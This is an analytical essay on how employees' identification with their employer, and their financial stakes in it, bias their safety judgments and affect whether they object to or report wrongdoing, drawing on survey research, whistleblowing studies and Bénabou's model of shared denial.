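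Employees also know their plant's record, and may give it low ratings because it has just had two shutdowns. The 2011 figures partly avoid this problem, since those events happened after the survey. But plants with trouble one year often have trouble the next, so the ratings might still reflect past events. Some detailed results were also unstable. For example, ratings of training correlated at −.46 with shutdowns in 2010 but only −.09 in 2011.

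Statements about the respondent's own duties, such as whether it was her responsibility to raise safety concerns, averaged 6.54 out of 7 and were nearly useless as a guide to performance. Statements about management's commitment to safety averaged 5.07 and were related to many more of the performance measures. Morrow and colleagues think people answer more favorably about themselves than about coworkers or the organization. A strongly identified employee might judge the company as favorably as she judges herself, but nobody seems to have tested this.

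Research in other industries has had similar results. In earlier meta-analyses that Morrow and colleagues summarize, safety ratings correlated at −.22 to −.39 with accidents and injuries, but at .43 to .61 with how safely employees said they behaved. The correlations with behavior are probably stronger partly because the same people rated safety and reported their own behavior. On 13 offshore oil and gas installations, the correlations with accidents were in the expected direction but weren't significant. In *The Missing Link*, Lyon (2007) found that neither the level of a hospital's safety climate nor how much staff agreed about it predicted injuries to caregivers or patients' outcomes after surgery. Other hospital research, however, has linked better ratings to fewer medication errors.

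### Correct rankings and inflated scores

Safety ratings can rank plants correctly and still be too favorable at every one of them. Suppose three plants deserve scores of 4.0, 4.5 and 5.0, and all their employees add one point out of loyalty. The plants then score 5.0, 5.5 and 6.0. The differences between plants stay the same, so the correlation between scores and shutdowns doesn't change and can't reveal the extra point.

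Uneven loyalty would distort the ranking more. If employees at the worst plant add 1.5 points and those at the other two add 0.5, the scores become 5.5, 5.0 and 5.5, and the worst plant ties with the best. Morrow and colleagues' results suggest that loyalty doesn't vary enough between American nuclear plants to completely hide real differences in safety culture. But the results don't show whether the industry's average of 5.61 out of 7 was deserved. The researchers point out that nobody has established what score a healthy safety culture should get.

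Site averages can track performance even if identification strongly affects each person's answer, because averaging about 46 people per site cancels much of the disagreement among them. Morrow and colleagues' test for differences between sites implies that only about 6 percent of the variance in individual ratings was between plants. The other 94 percent was disagreement among people at the same plant. Some of them had different jobs or supervisors, and some may have identified more with the company.

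The link between identification and safety ratings matters to anyone who relies on a single employee's opinion. Ratings in the nuclear survey had a standard deviation of about 0.8 points across individuals, but only about 0.2 across plants once chance differences are removed. If identification were as closely related to ratings there as on the Danish construction sites, an employee one standard deviation above average in identification would rate safety about 0.4 points higher than an average colleague, which is twice the standard deviation across plants. If a journalist interviewed one engineer, the engineer's rating might then reflect personal differences more than differences between plants. This is only a rough estimate of what is possible, because the Danish correlation may not apply to nuclear workers.

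No published study appears to have measured employees' identification, collected their safety ratings and compared both with an independent measure of the hazard. We therefore don't know whether strong identifiers overrate safety, weak identifiers underrate it, or both. Researchers could test this by adding two things to a survey like the nuclear one: a short identification scale and a question whose answer can be checked later, such as how many unplanned shutdowns the plant will have next year. If they compared employees at the same plant, differences between plants couldn't explain a gap between strong and weak identifiers' predictions.

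## When do strongly identified employees object or report instead?

Employees who identify with their company have a motive to believe that it does no harm, but if they become convinced that it does, they also have more reason than detached colleagues to want the harm to stop. Some evidence supports this second prediction, since among people who think a practice is bad for their group, strong identifiers object more than weak ones. At work, however, strong identifiers are much less likely to think a practice is bad for the group, and researchers don't know much about whether they report serious wrongdoing.

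### The normative conflict model

In 2008 the psychologist Dominic Packer proposed the normative conflict model to explain why loyal members usually conform to a group's norms but sometimes challenge them. A person experiences normative conflict when she sees a gap between what her group does and some better standard. That standard may come from her own morals, her profession or another organization, according to Dahling and Gutworth's *Loyal rebels?* (2017). One of their examples is a cook who objects when a restaurant throws away food it could give to a homeless shelter.

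The model predicts behavior from the combination of identification and normative conflict. Suppose the chemical plant where Ruth and Colin work routinely postpones its sensor tests.

| | Sees nothing wrong with postponing tests | Thinks postponing tests is bad for the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth (strong identification) | Conforms, and supports the practice | Dissents, and tries to change the practice |
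| Colin (weak identification) | Has little reason to defend the practice or oppose it | Disengages, by doing the minimum or leaving |

Objecting may annoy Ruth's manager and colleagues, so she will do it only if she cares enough about what happens to the plant. Colin sees the same problem, but he can get away from it by finding another job, and leaving would not hurt his self-image.

If identification makes people conform under some conditions and dissent under others, the two effects could cancel out in a survey that combines those conditions. This may be why earlier research had not found that strong identifiers dissent more in general, as Packer (2010) notes in *The Interactive Influence of Conscientiousness and Openness to Experience on Dissent*.

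### Disagreeing with fellow students

Packer and Chasteen (2010) tested the model in four studies. In two experiments, people thought about how a norm could harm either their group or themselves. Strong identifiers were willing to dissent after thinking about harm to the group, but not after thinking about harm to themselves. In another study, strong identifiers who recalled past disagreements said they had spoken up for the group's sake.

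The fourth study used a simulated online chat room, which Packer describes in his later article. A student reads that her university has a drinking culture, then joins what she believes is a discussion with three other students. She rates her concern about drinking on a six-point scale, with her rating visible to the others, and learns that they all chose 1 or 2. She then replies to one of three messages in favor of drinking. Nobody tells her whether to agree, so a critical reply is a real but mild act of dissent.

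When Packer used this method with 33 students at Ohio State University, about a third disagreed with the message they answered, and identification made no difference. The students most likely to disagree were both conscientious and open to new ideas. The result is compatible with the model, because the sample was very small and the analysis didn't separate students who thought drinking was harming the university from those who didn't. It also suggests that some people speak up because of their personality, however they feel about the group.

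Dahling and Gutworth describe similar results from other groups. Players in a recreational soccer league who identified strongly with their team were more likely to propose different goals when the team's goals were unambitious. Strongly identified Republicans were more willing to defend the Affordable Care Act to other Republicans if they felt normative conflict and were anxious about the party's future. But none of these people risked their jobs by disagreeing.

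### Breaking the employer's rules for its own good

Dahling and Gutworth tested the model in the workplace by studying constructive deviance, or breaking an organization's rules to help it or the people it serves. For example, a waiter might accept an expired gift certificate so that the restaurant doesn't lose a regular customer. In the larger of two tests, 539 full-time American employees rated their identification and normative conflict. A month later, they rated how much they agreed with statements such as "I violate organizational policies to save the company time and money."

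The table shows the predicted average agreement on a five-point scale, calculated from the published coefficients, for people one standard deviation above or below average on each measure.

| | Low normative conflict | High normative conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Strong identification | 1.85 | 2.75 |
| Weak identification | 1.87 | 2.33 |

Among employees who thought the rules were bad for the organization, strong identifiers scored about 0.4 points higher on rule-breaking than weak identifiers, or half a standard deviation. Among employees who were content with the rules, identification made no difference. The model predicts more conformity from strong identifiers in this group, but so few people in it broke rules that there was little room for a difference to appear. An earlier test with 102 working students had a similar result.

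However, identification and normative conflict correlated at −.57. If both scores follow a bell curve, about 31% of employees with above-median identification would also be above the median on normative conflict, compared with 69% of those with below-median identification. Strong identifiers are therefore less likely to see a problem, though more likely to act when they do. Overall, they broke rules slightly less than their colleagues (r = −.10).

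Dahling and Gutworth argue that loyal employees dissent because they feel uneasy about the gap between what the organization does and what it should do, and want to reduce that unease. Consistent with this, stronger identification was associated with more rule-breaking only among people who often felt uncomfortable at work. But in their regression, the same increase in normative conflict was associated with about a third less additional discomfort among strong identifiers than among weak ones. Loyal employees may partly reassure themselves before they become uneasy enough to act.

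These results are more about inefficient rules than misconduct. While developing their questionnaire, Dahling and Gutworth removed two statements that fitted less well with the others. One was that the organization has rules that are dangerous to follow, and the other was that it has rules that encourage immoral behavior. Most of the statements they kept are about wasted effort and unfulfilled potential. An employee who ignores a pointless form to help a customer might not report a colleague for falsifying accounts.

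Gutworth (2013), in *Applying the Normative Conflict Model to Organizational Deviance*, found that employees' sense that something is wrong (normative conflict) could lead to either constructive or destructive deviance, depending on how emotionally committed they were to the organization.

### Whistleblowing

Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing to someone who may be able to stop it. An employee can do this internally, by telling a manager or calling the company's hotline, or externally, by going to a regulator or a journalist.

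Research on attachment to an employer and speaking up has had mixed results. Dahling and Gutworth list three studies in which identification was linked to more constructive deviance, one in which it was linked to less, and two that found no relationship, including one on whistleblowing. These studies don't necessarily contradict each other, because they examined different behaviors and sometimes different kinds of attachment.

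The evidence is more consistent for employee voice, which means offering suggestions or raising concerns. *Relationship between organizational identification and employee voice*, a meta-analysis of 40 studies, found that employees who identified more strongly with their organization spoke up more. But voice also includes suggestions such as a better shift schedule, which take no courage to make and don't accuse anyone of wrongdoing.

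In *Psychological mechanisms linking ethical climate to employee whistle-blowing intention*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2018) surveyed 667 employees of Chinese organizations in two waves. Employees who thought their workplace was ethical were more willing to report wrongdoing internally. Organizational identification helped explain this, as did moral identity, the degree to which being a moral person is part of someone's self-image. The result fits the idea that loyal employees want to fix problems, but employees in an ethical workplace also have reason to expect that managers will listen.

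As with rule-breaking, intentions are weak evidence of behavior. Strong identifiers may also exaggerate their willingness to report, because reporting is what a good member of a good company would do. The available studies suggest that identification makes people somewhat more willing to raise problems internally, but they don't reliably estimate its effect on actual reports of crimes.

Identification probably also affects internal and external reporting differently. An internal report gives the company a chance to correct itself quietly, while an external one may damage it. Some of Burt's respondents gave this as a reason for being franker with internal auditors than with external ones. Identification may therefore increase internal reports and reduce external ones, a difference that a single measure of "whistleblowing" would hide. The workplace probably affects reporting more than the employee's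 own traits do. Strategic Finance's *Strong team identity and internal whistleblowing* notes that situational factors, such as a culture that supports reporting, have explained intentions to report more consistently than personal characteristics have.

### When wrongdoing ends the bond

An employee who discovers wrongdoing may stop identifying with the company. She may even disidentify with it, defining herself partly by her opposition to what it stands for. An employee who identifies weakly with the company may seldom think about it outside work, whereas one who disidentifies with it may be proud of not sharing its values.

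In another of Dahling and Gutworth's surveys, of 288 employees, normative conflict correlated at .67 with disidentification, so people who thought their organization had harmful rules also tended to be embarrassed to belong to it. The survey can't show which came first, but the correlation makes it doubtful that most people who see a problem remain loyal critics.

Vadera and Pratt (2013), in *Love, Hate, Ambivalence, or Indifference?*, treat identification and disidentification as separate, so a person can be high or low on both. They use this distinction to predict what kinds of crime employees might commit, classifying crimes by their intended effect on the employer.

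| Relationship to the employer | Identification | Disidentification | Predicted kind of crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-identified | High | Low | Crimes meant to help the employer, such as misstating its accounts |
| Over-disidentified | Low | High | Crimes meant to harm it, such as sabotage |
| Under-identified | Low | Low | Crimes for personal gain, such as taking bribes, if the person is already self-centered |
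| Ambivalent | High | High | Either of the first two, depending on what the employer does next |

The predictions are about which crime an employee would commit if she committed one, and presumably most employees in every row commit none. Vadera and Pratt give examples but no data. Jeffrey Skilling, a former chief executive of Enron, told the court that he "bled Enron blue", though a defendant has an obvious reason to call himself devoted. A bank teller who came to dislike his employer after a reorganization began cashing checks he knew were bad.

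According to Vadera and Pratt, a scandal may push ambivalent employees into outright opposition, while a widely admired act by the company may make them over-identify. They base this on experiments about attitudes to stigmatized groups rather than employers. *Ambivalent identification as a moderator* partly tests the idea. Among 198 employees, those who identified strongly did less to harm their employer, but only if they had few mixed feelings about it. A second study, in which 228 employees responded to a scenario, had broadly similar results. Neither study shows that a scandal turns ambivalent employees against a company.

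The theory also has implications for reporting. Vadera and Pratt expect over-identified directors to deal with crimes against the company "in house", and perhaps to collude in crimes that benefit it. Directors who disidentify might quickly alert the press. One person could also move from one position to the other. Suppose Ruth complains to the plant manager about the missed tests, then to head office, and hears nothing for a year. By the time she calls the regulator, she may score 1.5 on the identification scale. A researcher who surveyed her then would conclude that weak identifiers blow the whistle, although strong identification led her to complain in the first place. (The same problem arises in interpreting public resignations, including those from AI companies.)

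### What tips the balance

Whether an employee defends her company or objects probably depends first on how certain she is of the facts. She can't feel conflict over a practice she thinks is harmless, and she can go on thinking so while the evidence is ambiguous. But certainty doesn't guarantee an objection, since Ploeger and Bisel's respondents still defended their employer to some extent when the facts were clear.

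An employee's other identities also matter, as the studies of auditors' professional identity and salespeople's moral identity suggest. Someone who sees herself as both a loyal employee and an honest person may find that she can remain both only by objecting.

An organization's stated values can make an objection look loyal or disloyal. *The Impact of Individualist and Collectivist Group Norms* reports two experiments, with 113 and 87 participants, in which people evaluated a group member who agreed or disagreed with the group. Where the group's norms favored collectivism, people preferred the member who agreed. Strong identifiers showed less of this preference when the norms favored individualism. A company that convinces its staff that it values dissent might therefore get more of it from its most loyal employees. A written policy is unlikely to be enough if employees know that the last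 person who complained was punished.

Who else is making the criticism may also matter. In experiments with left- and right-leaning Israelis, *Social Identity and Dissent* found that strong identifiers were more willing to break with their own side's norms when doing so also opposed the other side. They were especially ready to punish members who deviated toward the other side. So an engineer whose safety complaint repeats what a hostile campaign group has been saying may have more trouble with loyal colleagues than one who raises the same problem before the group does.

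Whether the harm falls on the company or on outsiders may be the most important condition for misconduct, but it is the least studied. Packer and Chasteen compared harm to the group with harm to the individual member. Many corporate offenses benefit the company, at least for a while, at the expense of customers or neighbors. The model predicts that an employee will object in such cases only if she thinks the practice will eventually hurt the company too, or if she considers decent treatment of outsiders part of what the company should be. Dahling and Gutworth cite research in which strong identifiers dissented more when they thought about goals in abstract, long-term ways, so considering the company's position in ten years might make them more likely to object.

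Loyalty can also affect how large a harm seems. Tang (2018) found in three studies that people loyal to a group judged hostile acts by outsiders to be more harmful to it. A loyal employee might overestimate how much an investigation would damage the company, and so be less willing to start one.

### How much employees know

Employees often know about misconduct, even if many never report it. In a 2009 survey by the accounting firm KPMG, which Vadera and Pratt cite, 74 percent of employees said they had seen or had firsthand knowledge of wrongdoing at their organization in the previous year.

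For *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. The cases came to light between 1996 and 2004, and most ended in settlements without an admission of guilt. Managers or directors revealed 64 of them. Dyck and colleagues credit employees with exposing 26 of the other 152, or 17 percent, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 22, auditors 16 and the Securities and Exchange Commission 10.

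Employees exposed 17 percent of the frauds, which is a lot compared with auditors, whose job includes checking the accounts, but not much given how many employees probably knew. Dyck and colleagues think that few frauds can happen without several employees knowing. If only ten employees had known about each of the 152 frauds, 1,520 could have exposed one, and fewer than 2 percent of them would have done so. The true share could be higher, since some journalists may have relied on secret tips from staff, and the data exclude frauds that a company stopped early after an internal complaint.

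Many employees had good reason to keep quiet. Of the whistleblowers whose names became public, 82 percent said that they were fired, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. George Galatis, an engineer who exposed problems at Northeast Utilities, said he wouldn't do it again.

Financial rewards made employees more likely to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the US government can receive 15 to 30 percent of what it recovers. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in healthcare, where such rewards are often available, but 14 percent elsewhere. Neither regulation nor flatter hierarchies explained the gap. This suggests that employees in other industries also knew about frauds and would have reported more of them for a large enough reward. Stock options may give them a reason not to report. The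 study didn't measure identification, so we can't tell from its data whether the employees who came forward were unusually loyal, unusually detached or neither.

### What anonymity adds

Employees also reveal information without making a formal report. *Tone at the Bottom* (Campbell and Shang, 2021) used the text of employees' reviews on the website Glassdoor to build measures of misconduct risk, which distinguished clearly between high-risk and low-risk companies. According to Good Jobs First, the nonprofit that supplied the study's database of violations, the reviews were anonymous and the words that indicated risk included "favoritism", "hostile", "harass" and "strict". Few of these words accuse anyone of a crime, but an employee who complains about favoritism may work in the kind of company where people falsify accounts, even without knowing about it.

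*Financial Misconduct and Changes in Employee Satisfaction* offers better evidence of inside knowledge. Employees' overall ratings of their companies fell by 0.20 standard deviations during years of financial misconduct. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average rating in those years would be at about the 42nd percentile of ordinary ratings. The drop was concentrated among older employees, those in the company's headquarters state and those likely to be managers, the groups best placed to know about the misconduct. Managers generally view their organizations favorably, but some evidently still lower their ratings when they learn something bad about the company.

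Anonymity helps mainly by protecting employees from the consequences of speaking. Whistleblowers hid their identity in 37 percent of the 27 cases of employee whistleblowing that Dyck and colleagues examined closely. Anonymity also lets employees criticize a company without facing colleagues who would see this as disloyal. But review sites attract people who feel strongly enough to write, and some of them have already left the company. The reviews may predict misconduct because weakly identified employees describe it accurately while loyal ones write nothing. Anonymity also doesn't remove the wish to think well of the company. If Ruth believes that the sensor was faulty, she will give the same answer whether or not she has to sign it.

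## What does a financial stake add to identification?

Ruth would have a second motive to believe the sensor was faulty if she owned shares in the chemical company, because a dangerous reactor would threaten her savings as well as her self-image. An employee has a financial stake in her employer when she gains or loses money as the company does well or badly. There is some evidence that employees with larger stakes report less fraud, and that people can sincerely misjudge a market their jobs depend on. But the main studies didn't measure financial stake and identification in the same people, so they don't show how the two combine.

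### Three ways the two could combine

Suppose a researcher asks employees to rate their plant's safety from 1 to 7. She also records whether each of them identifies strongly with the company (I is 1 if so and 0 if not) and whether each has a large stake in it (S is 1 or 0). She can then fit this equation:

favorable judgment = b₀ + b₁I + b₂S + b₃(I × S) + error

b₀ is the average rating from employees with neither strong identification nor a stake, b₁ is the difference that strong identification makes for people without a stake, and b₂ is the difference that a stake makes for weak identifiers. The product I × S equals 1 only for employees who have both, so b₃ is how much the combined effect differs from the sum of the two separate effects. The table shows average ratings with invented values of 4.0 for b₀, 0.6 for b₁ and 0.5 for b₂.

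| | Neither | Identification only | Stake only | Both | Product term (b₃) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two biases add up | 4.0 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 0 |
| Each strengthens the other | 4.0 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 5.5 | +0.4 |
| One stands in for the other | 4.0 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 4.7 | −0.4 |

All three are plausible. The biases would add up if they worked separately, for instance if identification made Ruth trust the plant manager while her shares made her hope he was right. They would strengthen each other if money gave her a motive to excuse the plant and loyalty gave her a respectable reason to do so. One would substitute for the other if either alone was enough to make her dismiss a doubtful sensor reading, because adding the second would then change little.

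Identification can also be a proxy for a stake that the researcher didn't measure. Suppose identification and stake each have a standardized effect of .20 on favorable judgment and correlate at .5. In a survey that omits stakes, the estimated effect of identification will then be .30 (.20 + .5 × .20), a third of which is due to the stake. This error inflates b₁ and is unrelated to b₃, but it could affect any survey of employees who own shares.

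The product term is hard to estimate. Employees can't rate safety above 7, so in a workforce with very high ratings, this limit alone may produce a negative b₃. With four equal groups, the standard error of b₃ is twice that of identification's average effect, so detecting an effect of the same size takes four times as many people. At a company where nearly everyone has a large stake, S hardly varies, so the researcher can't estimate b₃.

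### Stock options and silence about fraud

A stock option is the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. Employees profit from it only if the share price rises above that level, so someone with many options has a reason to keep quiet about false accounts that hold the price up. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) looked for this pattern in 784 shareholder lawsuits over alleged misreporting at 663 companies between 1996 and 2011. The table gives the average size of option grants to rank-and-file staff, using figures from Posner's (2016) commentary.

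| Companies | Options granted, as a percentage of all the company's shares |
|---|---|
| Accused companies, before the misreporting | 2.17 |
| Accused companies, during the misreporting | 2.49 |
| Accused companies, after it became public | 1.67 |
| Control group | 1.62 |
| Accused companies with an employee whistleblower, during the misreporting | 1.37 |
| Accused companies without one, during the misreporting | 2.44 |

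Companies without an employee whistleblower had granted 78 percent more options than companies with one. (Both averages are below 2.49, so the comparison must use a somewhat different sample.) Call and colleagues conclude that managers have an incentive to use options to discourage whistleblowing, and that the options seem to work.

The first of these claims looks weaker. The accused companies granted 0.87 points more than the control group during the misreporting, but they were already granting 0.55 points more before it began. So most of the gap can't be a response to the misreporting. Young companies that are short of cash may pay their staff in options and also be tempted to exaggerate their profits.

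The difference in option grants also seems too small to support the second claim. At a company worth $1 billion with 2,000 employees, grants of 2.44 percent would give the average employee options on $12,200 of shares, and grants of 1.37 percent would give her options on $6,850. If the share price then rose by 20 percent, she would gain $2,440 or $1,370, respectively. The extra $1,070 seems unlikely to be what keeps people quiet, because Dyck and colleagues found that most whistleblowers whose names became public said they had lost their jobs or seen their duties change. The options could matter more than this suggests, because they build up over several years and the staff who understand the accounts may get far more than the average. Most of the cases also date from before August 2011, when the Securities and Exchange Commission's main reward program took effect, so many employees had no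 reward to weigh against their options.

Sloan (2016), in *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, called the evidence largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects. Call and colleagues also describe it as circumstantial, since they couldn't observe why employees did or didn't come forward. Companies with generous option plans may be pleasant places to work and have more loyal staff, in which case the options would be a proxy for identification. Or employees with options may never have noticed the fraud. A company-level record of who reported can't distinguish an employee who knew and kept quiet from one who sincerely thought the accounts were fine.

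### Paying people to be accurate

Experimenters can get closer to what people privately believe by paying them for accuracy. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, put 112 people into groups of four. Each group had a buyer and a seller of a fictional company, and an agent for each. All four read the same information. After advising their clients, the agents privately told the experimenter what they thought the company was worth. They earned an extra $3 if their estimate was within $3 million of the $14 million valuation made by a panel of professors.

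The sellers' agents gave an average private value of $17.6 million and the buyers' agents $9.8 million, so working briefly for one side had changed what people seemed to believe. The agents knew their role had influenced them but underestimated how much. The buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the professors'.

Moore and colleagues conclude that being accountable to a client influenced agents' beliefs more than money did. Some agents received a fixed $9. Others received $3 plus either 50 cents for every million dollars by which the sale price favored their client, or up to $10 that the client could award afterwards. The method of payment had no significant effect on the bias in private values.

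This is good evidence that affiliation can bias people without a financial stake, but weak evidence that a stake adds nothing. The $7.8 million gap between the two sides was worth only $3.90 to an agent on the 50-cent scheme. The experiment also had only 56 agents across six combinations of role and pay, about nine in each. Their estimates varied so much that the gap would have had to differ by roughly $8 million between two pay schemes for the difference to be statistically significant. The experiment could therefore have missed a pay scheme that doubled the bias.

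In another experiment, Moore and colleagues paid every agent a fixed $9 and varied how well agents knew their clients. Agents who never met the client erred by $1.4 million in the client's favor, compared with $3.5 million among those who sat beside the client or had a short conversation first. The difference may have been due to chance (p = .11). The other experiment varied pay but not closeness, so we can't tell from either whether money matters more to people who feel close to the side they represent.

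Moore and colleagues suggest that money may bias beliefs less than social motives do because it is an obvious motive. Someone paid to argue for a client can explain her behavior to herself without changing her mind, whereas someone who does it for social reasons may resolve the inconsistency by coming to believe what she said. If so, a financial stake might make a loyal employee's private beliefs a little more realistic, and b₃ would be negative. But other experiments show that money can bias private beliefs too. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) describes one in which people assigned to be future buyers or sellers predicted prices that suited their financial interests, even though accurate predictions paid better.

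The closest evidence for a positive product term comes from the survey of Chinese textile employees, in which entitlement was more strongly linked to rule-breaking among people who identified with the company. However, entitlement is a personality trait, and a person can have a lot of it without owning any shares. None of the studies of stakes in this section estimates b₃.

### Sincere optimism at Google and on Wall Street

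People who bet their own money or prizes on a prediction have some reason to say what they really think. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied internal markets at Google and two other companies. Google employees used play money to trade contracts on the company's goals, such as whether a project would meet its deadline. If a contract paid 1 unit when the project was on time, a price of 0.70 implied a 70 percent chance that it would be. Each quarter, Google converted the play money into raffle tickets for prizes worth $10,000 in total.

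Contracts on outcomes that were good for Google tended to be overpriced, mainly because employees were too optimistic about deadlines. Contracts on product quality and popularity weren't significantly overpriced. According to the 2013 working paper, new employees traded more optimistically than others, as did project team members and their friends. The bias had essentially disappeared by the end of the sample, as traders gained experience and unsuccessful ones stopped trading.

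Some of this optimism may have been tactical, since a team that bets on meeting its deadline looks confident to its managers. But the bias also grew when Google's share price rose. On a day when the shares went up by 2 percent, contracts on good outcomes were priced 3 to 4 percentage points higher than usual, and the effect was gone within two days. Cowgill and Zitzewitz attribute this to the mood at the company. Teams had no obvious reason to impress their managers more on those days, so at least part of the optimism was probably sincere.

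The share-price effect could come from a financial stake or from identification, since an employee may be cheerful because her shares are worth more or because the company's success feels like her own. The analysis divided traders by job, location and length of service, but not by shareholding or identification. Longer-serving software engineers at headquarters were less optimistic than other traders, although they had probably been given more stock than recent graduates. This is weak evidence against a simple effect of ownership, because these engineers also had more experience of missed deadlines, which may have mattered more.

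Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, studied a much larger bet, the homes that people in finance bought for themselves. They used public records to follow 400 mid-level managers whose firms traded or issued mortgage-backed securities. If these managers had known that house prices were about to collapse, they should have sold homes, or at least avoided buying more. The comparison groups were 400 stock analysts who didn't cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who didn't practice real estate law.

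| In 2005, per 100 homeowners | Mortgage managers | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought an additional home or moved to a more expensive one | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Sold a home without replacing it | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |

The managers bought more housing at the height of the boom, when people knowingly selling bad mortgages would have bought less. After adjustment for age and for whether people already owned several homes, managers made about 7 more purchases per 100 homeowners than analysts did, a clearly significant difference. The gap with lawyers was smaller and could have been due to chance. These results make it unlikely that most of the managers privately expected a crash.

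Their stake in housing may not have produced the belief. People who are optimistic about house prices may choose to work in mortgages, just as people who worry less about chemicals may choose to work for companies that make them. The managers' incomes also rose faster during the boom than the analysts', so they had more to spend. Cheng and colleagues add that even someone who weighed all the available information rationally might have missed the bubble.

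They examined homes instead of trades in the employer's shares partly because loyalty can affect what people do with those shares. They also note that bad incentives and mistaken beliefs can reinforce each other. A lender who earns money on every loan has little reason to check borrowers, and even less if she thinks house prices will never fall. This is an argument for a positive interaction between incentives and beliefs about a market, which isn't the same interaction as b₃.

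### Does owning shares raise identification?

A stake might also affect judgment indirectly, by making an employee identify more with the company. Owning shares gives her a reason to say "we" and to feel that the firm's successes are her own. She may also come to feel psychological ownership, the sense that something is "mine" whether or not she legally owns it. An engineer can feel that a reactor is hers after running it for ten years. Legal ownership doesn't guarantee this feeling, and someone with a few shares in a pension fund doesn't have it. Psychological ownership differs from identification because it concerns what belongs to a person rather than who she is. Shares probably encourage both, especially when a company presents them as a sign of membership.

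If a financial stake raises identification, a researcher who holds identification constant could underestimate the stake's total effect. Suppose a large grant of shares raises identification by 0.3 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of identification raises the safety rating by 0.4 points. The grant then adds 0.12 points through identification (0.3 × 0.4), on top of its direct effect. In the equation above, those 0.12 points would be counted as an effect of identification. This could happen even if b₃ were zero, because a stake can increase identification without making identification's effect stronger.

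Identification can also lead to ownership, since loyal employees may keep shares that others would sell. Bénabou notes that company stock made up 58 percent of Enron employees' pension portfolios on average. Employees could have moved their money out of the stock at nearly any point, but most never did. Employees of the investment bank Bear Stearns held 30 percent of its stock until the last day. Employees at both firms may have kept their shares out of identification, inertia, or a belief that the shares were a bargain. A correlation between shareholding and identification would therefore not show that shares make people loyal. A better test would measure identification before and after a share grant whose size depended on something arbitrary, such as whether an employee was hired before or after a cutoff date.

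### A model of shared denial

So far the stake has affected each employee separately. In Bénabou's mathematical model, colleagues who share a stake can also affect one another's beliefs, even though they all see the same news and nobody learns anything from anyone else. Each employee decides whether to work on a project, and later receives

payoff = θ[αe + (1 − α)E]

where e is her own effort (1 if she works and 0 if she doesn't) and E is her colleagues' average effort. The share of her payoff that depends on her own effort is α, and 1 − α is the share that depends on theirs. The value of the project, θ, is positive if the project is sound. If it is flawed, θ may be negative, and then everyone who keeps working does damage.

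The employee also feels pleasure or dread now about what she expects to happen later. When bad news arrives, she can face it and stop working, or push it out of mind, feel hopeful for a while and carry on with a flawed project. But if she knows she habitually ignores bad news, she can't trust her own optimism much.

Suppose two employees, Ada and Ben, are developing a new reactor, and α is one half. Each person who works adds 5 points to both employees' payoffs if the design is sound and subtracts 5 from both if it is flawed. Each person who works also loses 1 point for working. At first, there is a 90 percent chance that the design is sound. Each point they expect to gain or lose later also gives them half a point of pleasure or dread today. Then they learn that the design is flawed. The table shows Ada's total.

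| | Ada faces the facts and stops | Ada denies them and keeps working |
|---|---|---|
| Ben faces the facts and stops | 0 | −1 |
| Ben denies them and keeps working | −7.5 | −7 |

If Ben stops, Ada has nothing to dread. Denial would let her look forward to 10 points, which is worth 5 today. But she would spend 1 point on effort and later lose 5, so she is better off facing the facts.

If Ben carries on, she loses 5 points whatever she does. If she faces the facts, she loses another 2.5 to dread, for a total of −7.5. If she denies the news as well, she loses 1 point to the effort of denial and 10 later, but her hopes are worth 4 points today. Because she knows she ignores bad news, she goes back to thinking she has a 90 percent chance of gaining 10 and a 10 percent chance of losing 10. That averages 8, and her hopes are worth half of it. Her total is −7, so denial is now slightly better.

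The practical cost of denial is the same in both cases, 6 points. What changes is the emotional benefit, which rises from 5 points to 6.5 because Ben's denial has given Ada something to dread. Ben is in the same position, so the two of them can settle into shared realism, where each gets 0, or into shared denial, where each gets −7. In general, both outcomes are possible for some strength of hope and dread whenever

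(1 − q)(θ_H − θ_L) < (1 − α)(−θ_L)

where q is the chance that the project is sound, and θ_H and θ_L are its values when sound and flawed. The right-hand side measures the harm that colleagues' denial does to an employee. In the example, the condition is 2 < 5.

Denial doesn't spread when colleagues' overconfidence does no harm. Bénabou gives the example of a bank making ordinary mortgages, which usually stay profitable in a mild recession. An employee there benefits if her colleagues keep lending despite bad news, so the news is less painful and easier to accept. In a hierarchy, managers affect their staff's futures more than the staff affect theirs, so denial tends to spread downward.

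A stake makes shared denial easier to sustain because it ties an employee's future to what her colleagues do. In the example, if Ben is in denial, Ada gets −15 × (1 − α) by facing the facts and −7 by joining him, so she joins him only if 1 − α is above about 0.47. Bénabou notes that social identity can also raise 1 − α, because someone who identifies with her colleagues cares about their payoffs too.

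The model therefore doesn't give b₃ a fixed sign. Suppose that identification and shares each add 0.03 to 1 − α. If 1 − α starts at 0.41, either one alone raises it to 0.44, which isn't enough, but together they raise it to 0.47, just past the threshold. The two would then appear to strengthen each other. If 1 − α starts at 0.44, either one is enough and adding the other changes nothing, so they would appear to substitute for each other. Two companies with different starting points could give opposite results even if the psychology were identical.

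The model shows that sincere collective denial is possible among people who respond sensibly to their own hopes and fears, not that it is common. When Bénabou published it, he wrote that nobody had formally studied such motivated thinking at the level of a firm, and he relied on case studies of organizations such as NASA and Enron. The numbers for Ada and Ben were chosen to produce both outcomes. With slightly weaker hope and dread (0.4 points instead of 0.5), Ada would face the facts whatever Ben did.

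### A stake is different from wealth

An employee who sells her shares no longer loses money when the company's reputation suffers, and the proceeds may make it easier for her to object. Suppose an engineer expects that reporting a hazard would cost her two years' salary, or $400,000. If she has $500,000 in cash, she can afford that. If she instead has $500,000 in company shares and her report would halve their price, she would have only $250,000 to live on, so she has much more reason to stay quiet.

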